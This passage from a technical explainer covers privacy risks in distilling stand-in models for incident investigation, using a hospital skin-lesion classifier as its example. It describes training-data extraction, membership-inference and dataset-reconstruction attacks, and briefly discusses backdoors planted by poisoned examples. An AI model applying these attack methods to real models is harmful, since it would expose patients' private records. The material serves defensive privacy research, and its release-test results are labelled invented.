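In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer and explanation, but changed some of the wrong options. The output and the original had a similarity score of 0.986 based on meaning, but only 0.70 based on the number of changed characters. A character-based check with the usual threshold of 0.9 would have missed the match. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that character matching would undercount the repeated data by a factor of ten.

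Two experiments tested whether the repeated text was useful for training. In the larger one, a base model trained on about 930,000 extracted texts scored 60.5% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.2% for another trained on a similar number of the original examples. The model trained on extracted texts did better on school mathematics (78.5% against 73.8%) but much worse on following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). In the smaller experiment, training on 57,000 extracted mathematics problems also recovered most of the original performance.

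They conclude that distillation is partly an indirect way of training on the original dataset, which is plausible when the student trains on the teacher's text. But they measured the new models' skills, so the experiment shows that the value of the data survives a second round of training without showing whether the new models repeat individual records.

Similarity of meaning is also a better measure for mathematics problems than for personal records. Notes about two patients can mean almost the same thing and differ only in the name and date of birth, which identify the patient. An exact match matters more for those details.

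This extraction method works only if the attacker controls the markers around a prompt. Commercial services usually prevent that, but anyone who runs a stand-in model on their own machine can control them.

### Releasing a shrunken dataset

An owner might prefer to release data instead of a student model, so that investigators can train their own model. One way to do this is dataset distillation, which produces a small set of artificial examples that can train a model about as well as the real ones. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version that replaced 50,000 photographs with 100 artificial images. With a later method, a model trained on 10,000 artificial images classified 85.5% of test photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for a model trained on the real dataset.

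Some of the best methods adjust the artificial images until training on them changes a model's weights at each step in nearly the same way as training on the real photographs would. The images therefore contain a lot of information about how the owner's model learned, even though they often look like noise and so seem safe to publish.

Chen and colleagues exploit this in three stages. First, the attacker trains models on the artificial images and works out from how the loss falls which method and model design the owner used. The attacker can then train a local model that closely imitates the owner's. Second, the attacker uses the local model's internal values to infer whether a given photograph was in the real dataset. Third, the attacker uses an image generator to try to reconstruct photographs from that dataset.

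They report that all three stages succeed, but their test of the third is weak. They count a reconstructed image as a member of the real dataset if the owner's model puts it in the intended class. By that standard, any convincing picture of a melanoma would count, even if it resembled no patient's photograph. The second stage is a clearer threat to the hospital's patients. The first also matters to an owner who chose this method to keep the model secret, because it gives the attacker an imitation of the model.

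### Evidence that distillation reduces memorisation

The strongest evidence in favour of distillation comes from Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They trained a large teacher model on a million passages of web text and distilled a smaller student from it on the same passages. For comparison, they trained a baseline of the student's size on the passages without a teacher. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly.

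| Model family | Distilled student | Baseline without a teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |

The Pythia teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not, and the student repeated only 18 of them. The teacher and the baseline had also memorised nearly everything the student memorised, and that text was unusually simple and predictable.

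Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the real next token a high probability, even in a passage so complex that the model can only memorize it. Distillation only pushes the student to match the teacher's probabilities, and a student that can't match them can spread its own over more tokens.

If that explanation is right, a student model big enough to imitate its teacher well may also memorise more. The owner may therefore have to choose between a more faithful copy and a more private one.

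Students that trained on the teacher's text had the same overall rate of memorisation, 0.07%, but they inherited 50 of the teacher's memorised passages instead of 18. Both numbers are tiny compared with a million passages, but even one inherited passage could expose someone's medical history.

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained student models on a teacher model's translations of its own training sentences. The students memorised less than the teacher but more than baseline models trained on the original human translations. They reproduced 3.4% more of those human translations exactly than the baselines did.

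Dankers and Raunak also looked for cases where a model produces the full translation when given at most three quarters of the sentence. For example, a student given only the Polish for "representation of Trinidad and Tobago" added "national football team". Such cases made up a 57% larger share of the students' exact reproductions than of the baselines', even though the teachers had passed on only about 18% of the original translations.

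### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A model can react detectably to a record without being able to recite it, so a student can pass Borkar and colleagues' recitation test but fail Jagielski and colleagues' membership test. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) ran both kinds of test on the same students. Membership was easiest to infer for creative writing, general questions and brainstorming. It was much harder to infer for classification and for questions about a supplied text, though the students repeated the most text from those two categories.

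Exact repetition and membership leakage can respond in opposite ways to the same setting, so an owner can't choose a distillation temperature that is best for both. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced exact repetition, but Jagielski and colleagues found that cutting it from 4 to 0.1 reduced membership leakage by a factor of about four at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The strength of the attack matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained teachers on half of a set of 11,000 instructions and answers, and used six methods to distill students on the other half. They tried seven membership attacks on the students and concluded that none of the distillation methods protects the teacher's data. The best attacks support this conclusion, with AUCs above 0.70 on one student and above 0.80 on another.

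The results are less alarming at a 1% false-positive rate, where the attacks found on average 18% of members from the GPT-2 teacher and 37% from the OPT teacher, but only about 1.6% and 1.8% from their students. Guessing would find 1%. Distillation therefore removed most of what these attacks could confidently detect. However, a better attack might have found more, because none of the seven trains shadow students as the stronger version of LiRA does.

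Model size had a smaller effect. The average AUC was 0.61 for the largest GPT-2 student and 0.58 for the smallest, which fits the idea that a student with less capacity retains less about individual records.

The choice of test data can also mislead. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compared 12 pairs of teacher and student models. Attacks were about equally accurate on both, but identified more members of the training data from the students. The non-members came from data released after the models, so the attacks may partly have distinguished old text from new. The difference between teachers and students may also only reflect where the attacks set their threshold, because if overall accuracy was similar, they must also have wrongly flagged more non-members from the students.

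| Study | What the student trained on | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Mainly the teacher's probabilities for separate data | Membership, with shadow students | Many records gain little or no protection |
| Zhang and colleagues | Separate data, by six methods | Membership, without shadow students | Much less leakage than from the teacher, but some remains |
| Cui and colleagues | Various, in published models | Membership, with newer text as non-members | Similar accuracy on teachers and students |
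| Borkar and colleagues | The teacher's probabilities or text, for the same data | Exact repetition | Less than half as much as a model of the same size |
| Dankers and Raunak | The teacher's translations of the same sentences | Exact or early completion | More than a model of the same size |

The two studies of repetition are harder to reconcile. Training on text instead of probabilities can't fully explain the difference, because the students that Borkar and colleagues trained on text also memorised less than the baseline. The task may matter, since a teacher's translations are more uniform than human ones and so could be easier for a small model to learn exactly. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

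Distillation probably helps a good deal when an LLM's owner mainly fears that the model will recite private text. It gives the hospital much less assurance, because a classifier that returns only labels and probabilities can't output a photograph anyway, and the remaining risk is membership inference.

### Records shown only to the teacher

An owner may also give the teacher private information during distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. The teacher often gets extra material, such as a correct answer, that the student doesn't. An owner making a stand-in could give the teacher the incident log and assume that its contents never reach the student.

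Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, show that this assumption is unsafe. Their attacker has a question and the confidential answer, and wants to know whether the owner used the pair in distillation. The attacker trains eight reference students without the pair, samples new responses from the target, and calculates for each token $y_t$

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{target}}(y_t) - \max_k \log p_k(y_t),$$

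where $p_k$ is the probability from reference student $k$, given the question and the preceding tokens. A positive $d_t$ means that the target found the token more likely than every reference student did. The attack adds up the positive gaps and gives the negative ones only a small weight.

In one experiment with mathematics problems, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap, so averaging over all tokens hid the evidence. A simple test of the loss on the confidential answers gave an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the new attack reached 0.92. An owner who used only the loss test would have wrongly concluded that the student in this experiment was safe. Across 15 students, the attack found between 21% and 74% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, with the highest figure for a student trained on medical questions.

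The attacker has to know the teacher, the student's starting model and the training settings. An owner who documents a stand-in carefully enough for investigators to trust it might publish all of these. The attacker also needs similar data for the reference students, but it doesn't have to come from the same source. When Lu and colleagues used a different collection of mathematics problems, the AUC fell from 0.83–0.93 to 0.72–0.88. Hiding the token probabilities also gave only partial protection, since a version of the attack that reads only the student's text still reached AUCs of 0.66–0.85.

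## Limiting and testing leakage before a stand-in is released

To limit what a stand-in leaks, its owner should first clean the transfer data and filter the original model's answers, then add a mathematical guarantee on leakage if the records are sensitive enough. Finally, the owner should attack the finished stand-in to measure what still leaks, and decide who may have it. These steps must come before release because the owner can't recall a model once other people hold its weights.

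### Cleaning the transfer data and the answers

Distillation does little to protect the transfer data, so the owner should start by removing every record it wouldn't publish. The hospital could use public photographs, or ones whose subjects have agreed to their release. The incident photographs also show patients, so the hospital can add the attacker's pattern to other photographs instead.

The owner should also remove anything that closely resembles the original's training data. Jagielski and colleagues consider this step necessary for protecting duplicated records. A second photograph of the same lesion, taken a month later, carries much of the same information, so the hospital should exclude every photograph of any patient in the training data, not just identical files.

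The next step is to filter the original's answers. With an LLM, the owner can drop any answer that matches training text exactly or nearly, or that contains a name or date of birth. It's better to drop the whole example than to blank out the detail, because a blank shows where the secret was.

If the original model is a classifier, the owner can give the student only the top label or rounded probabilities. This should remove some of the traces that training records leave in the smaller probabilities, but those probabilities also help the student match the original. If the incident was a leak of private text, an effective filter will also remove the failure, so a stand-in is the wrong method.

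The distillation method also affects leakage. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, membership attacks reached AUCs from 0.64 to 0.83 across methods. Swapping the two models' roles in the KL divergence reduced the leakage, while training on text the student had written increased it.

A filter catches only what its designer thought to look for. It would miss, for example, that a model rates red objects as slightly more bird-like because its training data included a red parrot. To limit traces like that, the owner needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising them.

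### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a result, whatever an attacker knows or tries. Let $A$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as the whole process that turns training data into a stand-in, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible results,

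$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the results are almost equally likely with or without the record. The $\delta$ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. It should be far smaller than $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of records, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/N$.

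The definition directly limits membership inference. Let $O$ be all the stand-ins that would lead an attacker to conclude that a patient's photograph was in the training data. If the photograph was there, the left-hand probability is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

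The table shows the limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a negligible $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most members an attack can find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit |

At an $\varepsilon$ of 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules nothing out. Swapping $D$ and $D'$ gives a second limit of 99.97%, which rules out very little. A model trained at that level may still leak very little in practice, but the owner can't prove that from the definition.

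The owner also has to check what counts as one record. If the hospital protects single photographs at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, a patient with five photographs is protected only at an $\varepsilon$ of 5, and the limit rises from 0.27% to about 15%. The same problem arises with text when the protected unit is a short passage and a patient's notes fill several.

The guarantee holds no matter what people later do with the result, as long as they don't go back to the private data. An investigator can query a protected stand-in a million times, or distil it again, without weakening the guarantee.

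### Adding noise during training

The usual way to get such a guarantee is to change how the model trains. In ordinary training, each example contributes a gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to do better on that example. In private training, the software shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds up the batch and then adds random noise. Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *DP-OPD*, write the update for a batch of $B$ examples as

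$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\eta$ the step size, $g_i$ the gradient of example $i$, and $\sigma$ the amount of noise. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. The clipping caps what one patient can contribute, and the noise hides whether that contribution was there.

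Keeping a separate gradient for each example takes extra memory and time. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also objects that private training defends against an attacker who holds the weights, when most deployed models reveal only their outputs. That objection is fair for a chatbot behind a web page, but the owner of a stand-in hands over its weights, so the stronger protection fits the risk here.

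### Noisy votes

Papernot and co-authors proposed another approach, private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), in 2016. The owner splits the private data into separate parts and trains one teacher model on each. The teachers vote on the label of each transfer example, the software adds random noise to the vote counts, and the student model learns only the winning labels.

If a patient's records are all in one part of the data, they can change only one teacher's vote. Suppose 100 teachers vote on whether a lesion is malignant, and the software adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 20 to each count. Moving one vote changes two counts by one each, so $\varepsilon$ is 2/20, or 0.1, per label. The noise reverses the result about 3% of the time when the vote is 90 to 10, and about 38% of the time when it is 55 to 45.

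The noise added to the teachers' votes is a problem for reproducing an incident. The attacker made the pattern for the original model, so it may fool some of the teachers but not others. The votes on the altered photographs would then be close, and the noise would do the most damage to the labels the investigator cares about. The privacy loss also grows with each label, and by simple addition 100 labels bring $\varepsilon$ to 10. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the owner still can't label very many examples.

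### Which data the guarantee covers

A guarantee for the stand-in's transfer data gives no useful protection to the patients in the original's training data. Khadem and colleagues add noise only while training the student, and they assume that the teacher is public or that its training didn't use the private data. Their guarantee is sound under that assumption, but the assumption is false in the hospital's case because its teacher was trained on the patients' photographs.

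Noise in the student's training limits the effect of changing one transfer example. But removing one patient from the original model's training data could slightly change that model's answers to all the transfer examples. If there are 3,000 examples and the student's $\varepsilon$ is 1, the guarantee for changing all of them has an $\varepsilon$ of 3,000, which is too weak to be useful. An owner who published "$\varepsilon = 1$" for such a stand-in would badly mislead the patients.

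To protect the original model's training records, the owner can retrain the model with differential privacy and distil the new version, or use PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). Both methods give a formal privacy guarantee, but neither uses the model that failed. The new teachers may not share its weakness, in which case the result is closer to a substitute model than to a stand-in for the original.

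The owner could instead keep the original and add noise to its answers. But the original was trained without protection, so one patient could in principle affect every answer, and each answer uses up part of the total $\varepsilon$. If the privacy losses are simply added together, a total of 8 over 1,000 answers allows 0.008 per answer. With that much noise, an answer with two options is right 50.2% of the time, even if the original is always right. Tighter accounting allows about 0.04 per answer, which raises this to 51%.

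Liu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation*, report much better results with a method of this kind. A generator creates the transfer images, so the method needs no private data, and the software adds noise to the signal from the finished teacher. The method would suit an owner who wants to keep the original. However, the proof compares two sets of gradients that differ for one example, not two teachers that differ by one training record. Before quoting the method's $\varepsilon$ to patients, the hospital should have an expert check whether the guarantee covers them.

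### What private training costs in accuracy

The study closest to the hospital's situation is Dufour and Duncan's *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025). They trained billion-parameter models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, using about 45,000 notes and the 50 most common codes. They scored the models with micro-F1, which combines missed and false codes into a number between 0 and 1.

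Without privacy, the model scored 0.52. At an $\varepsilon$ of 6, a student of privately trained teachers scored 0.33, compared with 0.30 for a model trained privately without a teacher. At an $\varepsilon$ of 2, the student scored 0.22 and the model without a teacher scored 0.26. The $\varepsilon$ was split between the student's two teachers. The student scored about the same as its teachers each time, so nearly all the drop in its score came from the noise in their training.

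Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how many of the claims in a model's text are true. They fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, asked it to write articles on the same topics, and had another LLM check each claim against the real article. They also tested VaultGemma, a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start.

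| Study and task | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Dufour and Duncan, diagnosis codes (student) | 0.52 | 0.33 at $\varepsilon$ = 6, 0.22 at $\varepsilon$ = 2 |
| Ramesh and colleagues, articles about AI | 37.7% | 33.8% at $\varepsilon$ = 16, 31.6% at $\varepsilon$ = 8 |
| Ramesh and colleagues, science articles (VaultGemma) | 50.4% | 39.5% at $\varepsilon$ = 2 |
| Liu, Ge and colleagues, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 97.9% at $\varepsilon$ = 10, 96.0% at $\varepsilon$ = 1 |
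| Liu, Ge and colleagues, hair colour in photographs | 88.7% | 83.0% at $\varepsilon$ = 10, 79.2% at $\varepsilon$ = 1 |

The losses are small for easy tasks and large for hard ones. Ramesh and colleagues' model had already scored 32.9% on the AI articles before fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned almost nothing from them at an $\varepsilon$ of 8. VaultGemma did no better on science than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the articles.

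A good score for predicting text isn't evidence that a protected stand-in still behaves like the original. *LLM-CEG* (2026) found that, after training on clinical text, private models predicted ordinary sentences better than a non-private one. But the test had only 50 sentences, and the non-private model had overfitted to the clinical text. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models often predicted text better while getting fewer facts right.

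### Whether the failure survives the noise

Private training limits the influence of rare records, one of which may have caused the incident. The differential privacy inequality applies to a poisoned example as well as to a patient's photograph. Suppose a backdoor would appear by chance in 0.1% of training runs. With one poisoned example and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, it can appear in at most 0.27% of them. With ten poisoned examples, the bound rises to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the chance rate, so the inequality no longer limits how often the backdoor can appear.

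The closest measurement comes from an experiment by Ramesh and colleagues on rare facts. They invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y", repeated each one between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, and trained GPT-2 for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an $\varepsilon$ of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

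These were facts rather than attacks, with only five at each frequency, so we can't infer how many poisoned examples a backdoor would need to survive. But the result suggests that a privately retrained original could easily lose a backdoor planted with a few dozen examples. A direct test would plant a known backdoor, train teachers with and without noise, and compare how often the trigger works on their students.

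Other failures are more likely to survive private training. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning didn't significantly disturb what the model had already learned, so a weakness inherited from a public base model may well remain. The hospital's pattern probably exploits features that many photographs share, which private training can still learn. Dufour and Duncan's results fit this. For coronary atherosclerosis, one of the most common codes, the private student scored 0.67 at an $\varepsilon$ of 6 and the non-private model scored 0.78, a much smaller gap than the average.

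Noise can also create failures that the original never had. The private models that Ramesh and colleagues tested omitted facts they had failed to learn and also generated false ones, often the same ones repeatedly. An investigator could mistake such an error for the incident, so a protected stand-in needs its own matched control.

### A release test for the hospital

Suppose the hospital has made two stand-ins. One is distilled from the original without noise, and the other comes from a teacher that the hospital retrained privately, with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each patient. The hospital decides what counts as a pass, then runs the same four checks on both.

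The first check uses planted records. The original model is already trained, so the hospital can't plant records in its training data and instead repeats the whole process with a new teacher. It makes 200 artificial photographs of very unusual lesions and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the new teacher's training data. Someone who doesn't know how the tosses came out then attacks the student and guesses which photographs were included. Unusual records are the easiest to detect, so this gives a rough estimate of the risk to the most exposed patients. However, it tests the process rather than the particular stand-in that the hospital will release.

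The hospital then runs membership attacks on the actual stand-in, using 1,000 training photographs and 10,000 photographs of other patients from the same clinics and years. It needs that many photographs from outside the training set because a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only ten false alarms in 10,000.

For a classifier, the search for near-copies covers whatever the hospital releases with the model, such as synthetic transfer photographs. Software finds the training photograph closest to each synthetic one, and a person inspects the closest pairs. For an LLM, the owner would generate thousands of texts and compare their meaning and any identifying details with the training data.

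Finally, the hospital reruns the incident with new patterns made with the attacker's method and uses speckle as the control. All the results here are invented.

| Check | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Planted records guessed correctly, out of 200 | 150 | 108 |
| Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, out of 1,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Near-copies among the released photographs | 3 | 0 |
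| Mistakes with fresh patterns, out of 50 | 25 | 9 |
| Mistakes with speckle, out of 50 | 1 | 6 |

The stand-in without noise reproduces the incident well but fails on privacy, because an attacker finds 40 members of the training data where guessing would find one. Deleting the three near-copies is easy, but it wouldn't prevent this attack.

The protected stand-in does well on privacy, since pure guessing would get at least 108 planted records right about one time in seven. But it no longer reproduces the incident. The pattern's estimated effect has fallen from 48 percentage points to 6, and Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p of 0.29, so the difference from speckle could easily be chance. Without the last check, the hospital would have sent investigators a safe model that they couldn't use to study the incident.

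The hospital could try a larger $\varepsilon$, but each version it releases adds to the total. Two stand-ins, each with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, give a patient the protection of an $\varepsilon$ of 2. The hospital therefore has good reason to run all the checks privately and release at most one version.

### Why passing the attacks isn't a guarantee

An attack gives only a lower bound on how much a model leaks, because a better attack may exist. For example, the attack by Lu and colleagues worked well where a simple loss test had done barely better than guessing.

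The release test should use several membership-inference attacks, because their results can differ greatly on the same model. Zhang and colleagues tried one that compares a model with its version from before fine-tuning. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 3% of one teacher model's training examples and 64% of another's. A different attack identified 62% for the first teacher. An owner who had run only the first attack would have thought that teacher almost safe.

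The same caution applies to Dufour and Duncan's privacy results. Their attacks had AUCs of about 0.5 on every private model, whether $\varepsilon$ was 2 or 6, and they conclude that having some noise matters more than the exact amount. But the attacks may have been too weak to detect a difference. The attacks used no shadow models and reached an AUC of only 0.57 on the model trained without differential privacy. The paper also doesn't report results at low false-positive rates, where a few exposed patients would show up.

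Small samples add to the uncertainty. The hospital's attack found 2 members out of 1,000, but the 95% Wilson interval extends to 0.7%, well above the 0.27% that an $\varepsilon$ of 1 allows, so the result is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't confirm it.

A formal guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if the owner has applied it correctly. The software might have a bug, or the $\varepsilon$ might apply to each photograph rather than each patient. An attack that clearly exceeds the guaranteed limit would reveal such a mistake. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper, warns against using a guarantee to justify deployment without further review, and recommends testing both privacy and usefulness end to end.

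### Who should receive it

The test results should decide how widely the owner shares the stand-in. Public release makes sense only if a guarantee with a small $\varepsilon$ covers the original's training data and the stand-in still reproduces the incident. Anyone can attack a public stand-in for years, including with methods that don't exist yet, so withstanding today's attacks isn't enough.

If the stand-in withstands the attacks but has no such guarantee, the owner can give it to a few vetted investigators under a confidentiality agreement. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly suggest that the level of disclosure should depend on its purpose. The agreement should forbid attempts to identify patients and require investigators to delete the model afterwards. It would be hard to enforce if a copy leaked, so the owner should prefer investigators who can keep the model on a secured machine.

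Neither of the hospital's stand-ins qualifies for public release. The one without noise also leaks too much to be shared outside the hospital, since an attacker could identify 4% of the patients with few false alarms. The hospital should keep both and let investigators rerun the incident on the original under controlled access.
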